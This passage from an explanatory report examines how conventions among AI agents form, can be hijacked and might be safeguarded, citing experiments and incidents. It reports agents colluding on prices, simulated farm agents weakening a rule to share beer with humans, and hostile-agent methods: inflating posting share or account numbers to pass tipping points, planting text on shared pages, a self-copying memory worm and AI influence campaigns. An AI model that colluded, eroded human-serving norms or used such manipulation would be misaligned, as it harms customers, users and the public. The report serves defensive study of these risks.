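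Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including manifestos against humanity and a joke religion about crustaceans. None started with a clearly autonomous account. One theme, writing about "my human", came from the site's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. That theme appeared in 17 per cent of posts before the shutdown and 4 per cent afterwards. Li attributes the drop to an interruption in the site's automatic suggestions.

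If that is right, the site's operator spread a habit through a large population just by suggesting it. But most agents apparently used the phrase because the operator suggested it, not because other agents used it, so it was hardly a convention. A convention should have survived the interruption better.

Neither study tracked whether agents adopted a practice because an attacker had promoted it, so someone could have hijacked a convention without anyone noticing.

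### Bad decisions and higher prices

The most direct harm would be a bad decision by a group of agents that people rely on. In some systems, one agent takes input from several others and then decides on a person's behalf, so an attacker only has to sway that agent. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied how hostile peers can make such an agent less reliable. They varied the number and capability of the hostile peers, and the length and style of their arguments.

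Groups can also drift without an attacker. Choi, Kim and colleagues simulated more than 2,500 debates on five contentious topics in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*. They found that agents that began neutral came to take sides and conformed significantly to the group. This would make a hijacking hard to prove afterwards, because the same shift might have happened anyway.

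A convention can also benefit the agents that follow it while harming everyone else. Collusion between pricing agents would be an example. Suppose two sellers each pay $6 for a product and can charge $9 or $10. Every day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are the same. If both charge $10, each makes $200 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $9 makes $300 that day, but if its rival matches the cut the next day, each makes $150 a day from then on. After three days, the seller that cut first has made $600, the same as if it had stayed at $10, and from the fourth day it is worse off. If it expects its rival to match the cut, it does better to stay at $10.

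A price of $9 can also be stable, because a seller that raised its price alone would lose all its customers. The two agents could settle on either price without exchanging messages, and customers pay more at $10.

Someone who wanted to push a market to the higher price could not simply add an agent that always charged $10, because the others would undercut it every day and take its customers. The agent would have to keep its price high only while the others did the same. The tipping points from letter games are therefore weak evidence about prices. Hijacking a market with such an agent is plausible in theory, but none of the experiments with committed agents involved pricing, so they do not show that it would work.

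### Can AI accounts change what people think?

Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about the effect on people. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to the reactions they get. A swarm also needs little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Its accounts could express the same view in many communities and like one another's posts. People often judge what is normal or reasonable by what others seem to think, so they might change their opinions to match a majority that does not exist.

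The article presents these harms as conditional. Its main historical example is a 2016 campaign in which a Russian organisation used Twitter accounts run by people to try to influence Americans. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the campaign's material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that such operations were slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits. It may, but people won't necessarily read or believe more posts just because more are produced. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise thinks that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is an open question.

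Such campaigns have begun. In September 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts and post about politics with little human help. The article calls the campaigns crude, and it relies on security researchers and on US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that the company had disrupted. The Iranian one included mass commenting.

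In the same month, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Mali and Ethiopia, still treated malicious swarms as plausible in the near future. The two descriptions can both be right, because agents that open accounts and post by themselves already exist, but a crude campaign may lack the memory and rapid adaptation of a full swarm.

Researchers also disagree about whether people feel pressure from AI systems that agree with one another. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a long line of work in which people apply social habits to computers. But it also describes a study suggesting that users treat AI as a search tool and do not see agreement between several agents as a sign of reliability.

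### What happens in mixed groups of people and AI agents?

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how AI agents influence a convention. They formed groups of 24 and varied how many members were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random and asked both to describe the same abstract shape. Partners then saw each other's descriptions and a score for their similarity, but nobody knew whether a partner was human.

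The researchers measured agreement by comparing the meaning of everyone's final descriptions. A score of 1 would mean that all of them were identical.

| AI agents in a group of 24 | Agreement at the end | Who moved more towards the other's way of describing the shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | Not applicable |
| 3 | 0.75 | Probably the agents |
| 8 | 0.53 | The people |
| 12 | 0.59 | The people |
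| 18 | 0.73 | The people |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, while larger minorities of agents seemed to make agreement harder. With 18 agents, the group agreed again, but largely adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. People in groups with few agents tended to compare the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents listed triangles and squares. The people in that group were also less satisfied with the final description than those in the group with three agents.

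Nobody had told these agents to promote anything. They started with similar descriptions because they ran on the same model, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. When Chen and colleagues told the agents in a group with eight agents to keep their own wording, final agreement fell by about 10 per cent. The agents' influence on the ideas in the description, relative to their influence on its words, more than doubled. Stubborn agents may therefore gain influence but leave the group more divided.

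People did resist to some extent. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated themselves about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description they thought came from an AI. In the group with 18 agents, this reluctance reversed. If that finding holds up, an attacker would benefit from hiding which accounts are AI and from having many of them.

The evidence is thin, however. There were only three agents in total at the lowest share and six people at the highest, which suggests that the researchers ran one group for each. Members of a group influence one another, so one unusual group could account for much of a difference. All the agents came from the Qwen family. People may also defend a political opinion much more firmly than a description of a shape.

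### Why might an attacker not bother?

Anyone who can post as an agent, or run commands on its host computer, can directly make that agent act. Changing a convention would be a slower and less certain way to get the same result. The malicious posts on Moltbook fit this view, since many were aimed at money, access keys or installed software.

An attacker has more reason to hijack a convention if they can join a population of agents, or write where the agents read, but can't break into the agents. Hijacking would also suit an attacker who wants the change to last. In some experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, agents kept an opinion after all its promoters were gone.

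Real communities may also be harder to influence than laboratory groups because their members give one another less attention. On Moltbook, 94 per cent of comments replied directly to a post. In the few conversations that went further, Li found that the traces of human prompting lost half their strength in less than one level of replies. Only 267 threads were long enough for this analysis, but an attacker on such a site probably could not count on agents to pass the message on and would have to keep posting to the main feed.

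Clear evidence and explicit rules also make hijacking harder. Bellina and colleagues' models conformed less when the right answer was easier to see. Magistrali and Shani's security-analyst agents mostly obeyed a firm prohibition under pressure, and Yang's Claude and GPT-5.5 groups still rejected the claim that the Earth is flat.

These defences do not help with a choice that looks arbitrary to the agents but matters to someone else. Suppose two websites offer a common tool, and a group of coding agents always downloads it from the first, each agent mainly because the others do. No rule forbids the second website, and both copies seem to work equally well. If an attacker controlled the second website and got the group to switch, every agent would run the attacker's software.

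## Can people steer AI conventions towards better outcomes?

People can steer AI conventions to good ends, and the case for doing so is strongest when a group is stuck on an option that is worse for everyone. A temporary push may then be enough, because agents have a reason to keep the better convention once most of them use it. The main experiments on guiding AI agents have tested harder cases, where a norm suits some agents better than others or requires an agent to give something up. Advocates and shared rules changed behaviour in these experiments, but in one 100-round test, a norm that required agents to give something up eroded under every set of rules the researcher tried.

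### When is one convention better than another?

Some conventions are arbitrary. If a group of agents says "blip" and could just as well say "dax", switching gains nothing and causes some failed exchanges. Steering can still help before a convention has formed, by sparing the group its early mismatches, or when two clusters with different words have to work together. But a convention is only arbitrary if the choice doesn't matter to anyone it affects. The coding agents that could download a tool from either of two websites had no reason to prefer one, but one site was an attacker's, so the choice mattered a lot to their users.

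Other conventions are inferior, meaning everyone would be better off with a different one. Suppose purchasing agents have settled on a date format that leaves out the time zone, so buyers and sellers both lose money on missed deliveries. A better format exists, but an agent that adopts it alone will not be understood. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) describes this trap in human societies, where everyone would gain from switching together but whoever switches first is worse off.

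Norms can also be contested, because what benefits one side harms the other. Anagnou and Salge cite the economist Peyton Young's study of how landowners and labourers divided the harvest in over 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Each division can sustain itself, but any change makes one side poorer, so anyone who steers such a norm favours one side over the other.

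Inferior conventions are the easiest to justify changing, since nobody has to lose once the change is complete and the agents will then maintain the new convention themselves. The hard part is checking that people outside the group don't lose either. In the pricing example, both sellers earned more at $10 than at $9, so the higher price would count as an improvement if only the agents mattered, even though buyers would pay more.

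Cooperation can look like an escape from an inferior convention even when it would not sustain itself. In a public goods game, each player can pay 1 into a pool, which is multiplied and divided equally among all players. With six players and a multiplier of 3, everyone ends up 2 ahead if all of them pay. But each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the player who paid it, so every player does better by keeping the money, whatever the others do. Ye and colleagues point out that telling players how many others cooperate is unlikely to help, because players would still have a reason to free-ride.

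Punishing free riders can make cooperation stable, but Anagnou and Salge note from earlier work on human groups that punishment can stabilize almost any other behavior too. An enforcement system therefore doesn't ensure that the norm it protects is a good one.

### Committed agents or incentives?

Suppose matching on A pays each agent 5, matching on B pays 3 and a mismatch pays nothing. If a share p of the agents it meets play A, an agent earns 5p on average by playing A and 3(1 − p) by playing B. A is the better choice when

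5p > 3(1 − p), or p > 3/8

Raising the payoff for matching on A to 9 changes the condition to 9p > 3(1 − p), which lowers the required share to 1/4. Ye and colleagues give the general rule that an agent should switch when more than 1/(2 + α) of its partners have switched, where matching on the new option pays 1 + α times as much as matching on the old one. In this example, α rises from 2/3 to 2.

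Committed agents make up the share p themselves. In a large population where agents play B and know the true split, more than 37.5 per cent would have to be committed to A for the rest to switch at the original payoffs, and more than 25 per cent after the raise.

Raising the payoff for matching on A from 5 to 9 would do nothing by itself. When nobody else plays A, an agent that tries it has no one to match with and receives neither amount. A bonus for playing A whether or not the partner does so avoids this problem. Any bonus above 3 makes A the better choice even for an agent that is alone in choosing it. Once everyone has switched, the operator can stop paying, because an agent that went back to B alone would earn nothing instead of 5.

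Another option is to reduce what agents lose when their formats don't match. If a converter let agents using different formats earn 2 each, A would be the better choice once a quarter of partners used it, the same as if A's payoff had gone up to 9.

However, agents seldom know the true split. The next table compares agents that know it with agents that remember five partners and choose whichever option would have earned more against them. The last column uses the tipping formula from Wyse and Foxall and assumes a large population that starts on B.

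| Payoff for matching on A | Committed share needed if agents know the true split | A-players among five remembered partners that make A the better choice | Committed share needed with this memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 16.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 2 | 2.9% |
| 9 | 25% | 2 | 2.9% |
| 13 | 18.8% | 1 | Any share above zero |

For agents with this memory, raising the payoff from 5 to 9 does not help. Two A-players out of five are already enough at 5, and one is not enough until the payoff passes 12. An operator who knew only the 3/8 rule would expect the raise to help a lot.

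These calculations assume that agents maximise their points. Language models also copy, favour some options for no visible reason and respond unevenly to their own history, so an operator would have to measure how a particular model reacts to a payoff before relying on these figures.

Committed members and a higher payoff can also work together. Ye and colleagues simulated 84 people in a network reconstructed from real contacts, with 16 committed members in the most central positions and some randomness in everyone else's choices. The population switched quickly when the new option was worth twice as much as the old one, but did not switch within the simulated time when the two options were worth the same. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2025, considers agents that can promise in advance to coordinate. It concludes that persuading agents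 to make the promise matters as much as getting them to keep it, so a sponsor with a fixed budget should not spend all of it on enforcement.

A temporary incentive is enough only when the new behaviour can sustain itself. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) studied a mediator that tries to move two learning players to a chosen outcome in a wider range of games. They proved that the mediator cannot always do this with information, even when it adds payments that shrink over time. Some outcomes require a payment in every round for as long as the mediator wants to maintain them.

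### Which convention wins if nobody steers?

Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) explains how a population can move between conventions without anyone planning it. Players respond sensibly to a sample of what others did in the past, but occasionally experiment or make a mistake. The convention usually survives these deviations, but very rarely enough of them coincide to move the population to another convention. In the long run, the population spends nearly all its time on whichever convention is hardest to leave by accident.

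In the payoff example, a switch from B to A is far more likely than a switch back. Suppose 20 agents all play B, know the group's split and pick the wrong option 5 per cent of the time. At least eight of them have to err in the same round to bring A's share above 3/8, which happens about once in 350,000 rounds. Going from A back to B takes at least 13 simultaneous mistakes, which is about four million times rarer. The group will therefore play A most of the time in the long run, but it could easily stay on B for as long as it is in use, so steering towards A mostly means making the switch happen sooner.

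A worse convention can outlast a better one. Suppose that an agent playing A against a B-player now loses 4 points, with everything else unchanged. Playing A is then the better choice only if more than 7/12 of partners also play it, which makes B the harder convention to leave, even though everyone would still score higher on A. Economists call B the risk-dominant option because it is the safer choice for an agent that has no idea what its partner will do. A group steered to A would stay there for a while, but chance would eventually move it back to B. Reducing the penalty for a mismatch would address the cause of this return, whereas adding committed agents would only move the group.

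### What have experiments on AI agents shown?

Baronchelli's *Shaping new norms for AI* (2024) distinguishes norms that a formal authority sets, norms that informal institutions promote and norms that emerge from below. The article is mainly about the norms people need for living with AI, and it warns that AI changes much faster than such norms usually form. AI agents present a partly opposite problem, because they can form a convention within a few rounds, before anyone has considered whether it is a good one. Researchers have tried guiding AI populations with common rules from above and with a few advocates from below.

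Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of whether advocates can spread norms, in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*. They put ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simulated café for two days. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", which started with norms and tried to spread them. All three opposed indoor smoking and loud talk, but only two supported tipping. The other seven agents had mixed preferences.

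In all five runs, all ten agents had accepted the rules against smoking and noise and were following them by the end of the second day. A smoker called Carlos put out his cigarette when another agent complained, lit up again 12 minutes later, and adopted the rule after an entrepreneur told him that smoking was prohibited. The next day he reminded someone else of it. Tipping also became the norm in every run, although five agents had started in favour and five against.

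Ren and colleagues credit the entrepreneurs with the tipping result, which is plausible but unproven. If an even split were equally likely to go either way, tipping would win all five runs about 3 per cent of the time, so something was favouring it. It could have been the entrepreneurs or the models' existing bias towards tipping. A group with no entrepreneurs, or with entrepreneurs who opposed tipping, would have separated the two explanations. The software also contributed much to the results by prompting agents to look for norms in their conversations, check them and take them into account when planning. Ordinary agents without this software might soon have stopped following the smoking rule.

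One simple way to guide agents from above is to give them all the same instructions. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) had six agents gather materials for two building projects on a small grid. Every ten turns, the program removed the agent that had contributed least, so each agent had a reason to hold back its rivals. The researchers scored each group from 0 to 1. Completed work made up half the score, and survival and the absence of conflict also counted.

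Groups of agents scored 0.249 under rules to be helpful, harmless and honest, 0.332 under rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the purpose, and 0.556 under rules developed through 30 rounds of automated trial and revision. The revised rules came close to the maximum, because the program always removed four of the six agents and no group could score above 0.6. They were also much more concrete, with an instruction to deposit materials before doing anything else. Communication made up less than 1 per cent of agents' actions under the revised rules, compared with 62 per cent under the helpful, harmless and honest rules.

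The rules steered the agents' behavior, but that behavior was hardly a convention, because the agents deposited their materials when a rule required it and would presumably have done so whatever the others did. The test does show that a well-meant general principle can leave agents without a common way of working. The revised rules had an advantage because they were scored in the same small world where the search had shaped them, so they may not work elsewhere.

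### Can selection produce better norms?

An operator can keep the agents that behave well and replace the rest, rather than persuading or instructing them. *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated society that ran from 2000 to 2050, with new norms each decade. A language model scored every agent on its behaviour and on its answers to a questionnaire about the current norms. High scorers survived, and the low scorers were replaced by offspring that mixed and altered the high scorers' traits. The population's scores stayed fairly steady when the norms changed, whereas the scores of agents that only learned from feedback tended to drop at each change.

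In the main experiments, however, the researchers wrote every decade's norms in advance and steered agents towards them. In an additional test, norms developed from the behaviour of the best-scoring agents, in a direction that the researchers chose. Li and colleagues warn that norms produced this way could be unethical and that regulators would have to check them periodically.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) applied selection to agents without telling them what to value. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In every round, a donor decided how much to give to a partner, and the partner received twice that amount. Donors saw how the partner had last behaved and a short chain of earlier donations, but they never met the same agent again. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote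 their own, and the process ran for ten generations.

Cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-4o it declined slightly in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash some runs improved before collapsing. The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent, and the two failures began with 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation depends on initial generosity passing a threshold. If so, someone could steer the outcome by making the first generation a little more generous. But with only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the two failures would be the two runs with the lowest starting donations even if starting levels had no effect. Nobody has tested the idea by setting the starting level deliberately.

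The researchers deliberately changed one feature by letting donors spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. Claude groups became richer on average, while Gemini groups became much poorer. Gemini agents punished their partners in 14 per cent of encounters, and Claude agents did so in fewer than one in a thousand. Punishment that supports cooperation in one population can therefore make another much poorer, so an operator would have to test it on the model in use. All three models in the study are now old.

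For the most part, the norm in this experiment formed without being steered. Selection may not have caused the improvement, since new Claude agents may just have written more generous strategies than the ones they read. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and adds a comparison group without selection to its own experiment, which is the right way to separate the two explanations.

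### Can a costly norm last?

A norm that benefits people but disadvantages the agents is harder to maintain. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tested such a norm in a simulated economy of 100 farms, each run by a GPT-6 Luna agent. Half grew barley and half grew hops, and they had to trade to make beer. Each farm then decided how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, the program replaced 40 farms with copies of others, copying farms in proportion to how much they had invested. Agents could also revise their own written principles.

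All farms in a run started with the same version of the principles. Every version included giving humans at least half of the farm's beer, though one allowed farms to give less when trading with a partner that did not share. The versions differed in how farms should treat partners that kept too much. The table shows averages from ten runs of 100 rounds each.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Units of beer given to humans | Trades completed |
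|---|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse partners that don't | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that aren't selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| The same, but relax when sharing is rare | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Sharing declined over time in every version. With the first three, it averaged about 6 per cent over the last 20 rounds. Revisions weakened the principle, attached conditions to it or crowded it out with advice about seeds, but the farms rarely abandoned it outright.

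Chassang's mathematical model gives a reason similar in form to the payoff example. Suppose sharers give away half their beer and trade only with one another, while selfish farms keep everything. A match between two sharers adds 0.5 to each farm's growth, and a match between two selfish farms adds 1. Selfish farms grow faster once they make up more than a third of the population, but sharers need more than two thirds. Generosity slows growth, so the norm that is better for humans is easier to overturn. Young's method of counting accidents therefore predicts that selfishness wins in the long run.

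The version that relaxes gives less and accepts more partners while sharers are in decline, which is meant to avoid this trap. It did best, but its advantage in beer delivered was only borderline significant, and it slowed the decline without stopping it. The simulation was also harsh, with very high rates of replacement and revision. An operator who prevented agents from rewriting the sharing rule would remove one of the two pressures against it, but farms that gave away less would still expand faster.

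Chassang's test steered a norm by setting the starting principles and then leaving the population alone. Of these experiments, it is the most informative about whether guidance lasts. None of them tests the kind of steering that is easiest to defend, in which a temporary push moves agents from an inferior convention to one that they then maintain because it suits them. The letter game could test this if matching on one letter earned a higher reward and the group started on the other. Researchers could then compare the effects of committed agents with those of a temporary bonus.

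### What has planned change among people shown?

Tipping points among people can be predictable when researchers know what people stand to gain and lose. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), participants gradually came to prefer a new option but paid a penalty for choosing differently from the others. A threshold model like the one in the payoff example correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm in 96 per cent of cases.

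Many groups remained stuck on a norm that had become harmful to them. Letting participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves did not prevent this, because they set it too high. Helping them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change led most groups to abandon the norm. This remedy is relevant to steering AI agents because it requires neither committed agents nor payments, but nobody knows whether agents would act on an announcement of those benefits or treat it as another untrusted message.

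Outside the laboratory, planners seldom know everyone's threshold. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) used mathematical models to study when persuading some people leads others to follow, with female genital cutting as their main example. They found that even among people who conform, this spillover could be anywhere from irrelevant to indispensable, and that ordinary differences between people can stop it.

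Approaching the most willing agents first can stop a change from spreading to the whole group. Suppose that, in a group of 100 agents, 40 will switch once 30 per cent of the group has done so, and the other 60 will switch only at 55 per cent. An operator can convert 30 agents directly. If all 30 are willing agents, the other ten willing ones follow, and the change stops at 40 per cent. If the operator instead converts a representative 30, made up of 12 willing agents and 18 reluctant ones, the remaining 28 willing agents follow and bring the total to 58 per cent, which is enough for the remaining 42 reluctant agents to switch too.

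Reluctant people are usually harder to persuade, which offsets some of this advantage. But an operator who controls the prompts can often convert a reluctant AI agent as easily as a willing one. In a group that mixes different models, it would make sense to start with the agents that their peers cannot sway, such as the Yi agents that hardly ever gave up their label.

Efforts to change a tradition can also backfire when it marks who belongs to a group. If one community drops the practice, another may hold on to it more firmly to remain distinct. Efferson and colleagues conclude that planners may first have to break the link between the tradition and the group's identity. AI agents may pose a similar problem, since Bellina and colleagues' models also followed their own group more readily.

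### Do the same levers serve bad ends?

Shared rules can also steer AI agents towards worse outcomes. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, when the rules told agents to sabotage opponents, hoard materials and put their own survival first, no agent survived and every group scored zero. Committed agents likewise push a population towards whatever option they were given.

But moving agents to a better convention can be easier than moving them back. In the payoff example, well-informed agents switch from B to A when 37.5 per cent of their partners play A, while a hijacker would need 62.5 per cent to play B to switch them back. Raising A's payoff to 9 increases the hijacker's threshold to 75 per cent. An incentive that stays in place therefore protects the better convention as well as promoting it. Committed agents that establish a convention and then leave do not protect it in this way.

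These methods also differ in who can use them. Anyone who can join a population can add committed agents to it, possibly in secret. Changing what every agent earns usually requires control of the platform or a lot of money, and is harder to hide. Ye and colleagues consider the use of committed minorities among people ethically difficult, because planners have to control some members directly. They prefer public campaigns that make a new behaviour more visible. Such campaigns leave the choice with the members, but do not settle who may decide what to promote.

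When norms are contested, the advantage can go to the wrong side, as it did to the selfish farms, and people may not agree on which side is wrong. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) treats as unsolved the problem of keeping the norms of a mixed system of people and AI in line with its members' values. It proposes both revising the norms and influencing the values, and influencing values amounts to steering people as well.

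When agents have nothing at stake, a good convention has no advantage over a bad one. The agents on the German wiki lost nothing by copying a word from the page, whoever had written it. A well-meaning operator and a hijacker would have about the same chance of steering such agents, and whoever wrote at the right moment would probably succeed.

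## Which safeguards could stop a convention from being hijacked?

No single safeguard would stop every hijacking. An explicit rule about the behaviour that matters has the best evidence behind it, but it only helps if someone has foreseen the choice agents will face. Limits on how much each agent can say would block an attacker who relies on talking more than everyone else, unless the attacker can open extra accounts. Identity checks, records of authorship and mixing models are supported mostly by argument, because the experiments with committed agents did not test them.

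| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole population | Simulations and small live groups | Many runs for each model, prompt and network | The test leaves out the convention that matters |
| Verifying identities | Calculations and proposals | Less privacy, and more power for whoever issues identities | One attacker obtains many identities |
| Recording and limiting what agents write | Proposals, and tests on related attacks | Agents share less | Honest agents repeat the attacker's text |
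| Mixing models | Indirect | Agents find it harder to agree | The models share a bias, or one leads the others |
| Fixing behaviour by rule | One live experiment | Less room to adapt | Nobody foresaw the choice |
| Resetting memory | No direct test | Agents lose useful experience | Other agents or shared text bring the convention back |

### Testing the whole population

Before releasing a group of agents, an operator could run it without attackers to see which convention it settles on, start it on an unwanted convention to see whether it recovers, and add committed agents to see how many it takes to flip it. De Marzo and colleagues ran the recovery test on nine models. For each model, they picked 20 pairs of opinions and started ten groups per pair with about 95 per cent of the agents holding the opinion that the model disfavoured. The magnet equation correctly separated the pairs on which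 groups kept that opinion from those on which they recovered, so an operator could use it to find the risky questions first and run full tests only on those.

Testing agents one at a time is not enough, as Magistrali and Shani's security alerts showed. Yet when Hammond, Chan and colleagues published their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025, they knew of no security tests on leading models that covered more than one system at a time.

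The test group also needs the same pattern of contacts as the real one. The next table gives median tipping points from *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, with committed agents placed at random among 10,000 simulated agents.

| Model | Stronger convention, anyone can meet anyone | Stronger convention, four contacts each | Weaker convention, anyone can meet anyone | Weaker convention, four contacts each |
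|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A test in which any agent could meet any other would have made Phi-4 look more than twice as resistant as it was when each agent had four contacts. It would have made Llama's stronger convention look less resistant than it was. Limiting contacts also changed which word won in two of GPT-4o's word pairs. In one, "she" beat "he" in at least 95 per cent of runs when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won most runs when each agent had four contacts.

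When De Marzo and colleagues increased group size from 20 agents to 500, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly, while individual bias tended to weaken. A small test group may therefore look safer than the large group an operator plans to release.

These tests take many runs. The network study used 200 for each share of committed agents, which was feasible only because it drew on stored probabilities instead of querying a model. Forecasting from records of normal operation needs fewer runs. When Magistrali and Shani used three recorded runs instead of twelve, the typical error of their original forecasts rose only from 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

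However, an operator can only test conventions it has thought of. OpenAI could hardly have listed in advance the names and rules its agents would develop on the German wiki. A new model version or a reworded prompt can also make earlier test results useless. Hammond and colleagues suggest introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that start behaving alike, which might catch some of what the tests miss.

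### Verifying who each agent is

De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a small group that posts a lot can have as much influence as a much larger one.

Suppose 100 agents share a message board and five of them are committed to "dax". If everyone posts equally often, those five write 5 per cent of the posts. If they each post ten times as often as each of the others, they write 50 posts for every 95 from the rest, or about 34 per cent of the total. For agents that follow the majority of the last five words they heard, the tipping point was 16.5 per cent. The five attackers would pass it by each posting just under four times as often as each of the others.

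The board could prevent this by counting agents instead of posts. For example, it could show only the latest position of each verified agent. The five attackers would then make up 5 per cent of what the others see, however often they posted. But if each attacker opened nine more accounts, 50 of the 145 accounts would be hostile, and their share would be back at 34 per cent without any of them posting unusually often.

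| What the five attackers do | What the board counts | Their share of what others see |
|---|---|---|
| Post as often as everyone else | Posts | 5% |
| Post ten times as often | Posts | 34% |
| Post ten times as often | Verified accounts | 5% |
| Open nine extra accounts each | Verified accounts | 34% |
| Open nine extra accounts each | Verified owners | 5% |

The last row assumes that every original agent has a different owner and that the board can tell who owns each account. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an automated form of the same attack, in which hostile agents copy themselves until their numbers overwhelm the rest.

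*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents could be identified. The company that runs an agent would attach an identifier to the agent's outputs, such as a line in each request to a website. The identifier can link to an "agent card" that names the underlying model, the user and the companies involved. A bank or website could then turn away agents without an identifier. Counting owners instead of accounts also has a precedent. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, collects identifying information from large traders so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

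Several proposals use public-key cryptography to make identifiers hard to forge. An agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2026 proposal by Kurtz and Krawiecka among them. Currently, though, most operators let agents use a person's login or a shared service account, so it is often impossible to tell from the records which agent did something.

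Identity checks have several weaknesses. Chan and colleagues note that people can run downloadable models on their own computers, outside any company's checks, and that an agent can use a website as a person would instead of identifying itself. Verification also doesn't stop a genuine agent from obeying an attacker's hidden instructions. Counting agents by owner treats a company's 200 agents as a single voice, even if they do different jobs.

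Identifiers also put privacy at risk. If agents do much of a person's work, a record of the agents' activity is close to a record of the person. A few companies could also gain a lot of power by deciding which agents count as verified. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that certifies websites. This would make identifiers easy to adopt but also easy for an attacker to collect, so it would not stop duplicate accounts unless the issuer limited how many identifiers each owner could have.

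An attacker can also gain exposure by having more contacts. The network study included an uneven network in which the best-connected agents had about 55 contacts, the least connected had four or five, and the average was just under nine. The median tipping point was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they held the least connected positions.

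Despite the differences between those figures, the committed agents supplied a similar share of what others heard in all three cases, between 16 and 18 per cent by a rough calculation. This is because an agent with 55 contacts takes part in more than six times as many conversations as the average agent, while one with four takes part in about half as many. An operator should therefore check the best-connected agents most carefully, or limit how many others any agent can reach. In a more even network, the best-connected positions gave less of an advantage, with a tipping point of 6 per cent. But the tipping point for random placement was also slightly lower, at 13 per cent, so evening out the contacts would not make a group safe.

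### Recording and limiting what agents write

The agents on the wiki mostly copied the page in front of them, so an operator may need to control the text as well as the agents. One approach is to record who wrote each piece of text, when and on whose behalf. Hammond and colleagues propose permanent agent identifiers and logs that reveal any later tampering. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, an advantage over human workers.

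Once other agents have copied a planted word, an operator who wants to trace it to its source needs to know what each agent read before writing, as well as who wrote each message. Suppose an attacker writes "dax" on a shared page and 20 honest agents then use it. A list of authors shows one suspicious author and 20 trustworthy ones, and deleting the attacker's message leaves 20 others for newcomers to copy. The wiki's public record doesn't include what agents read, but the activity logs that Chan and colleagues propose could, because they cover an agent's inputs as well as its outputs.

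Such logs are useful only if they are kept long enough. Chan and colleagues report that some providers promised business customers not to keep records of their models' inputs and outputs, and that one of them deleted its records after 72 hours. If a convention took weeks to spread, the records of how it began would be gone by then.

The operator can also limit who may write. Under the security principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. A technical block on writing would probably have kept OpenAI's agents from using the wiki as a message board. The limit must also cover text that agents save automatically. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes Morris II, an experimental worm that plants a self-copying instruction in a memory that several agents search. Any agent that retrieves the instruction can pass it on, even without permission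 to create new agents.

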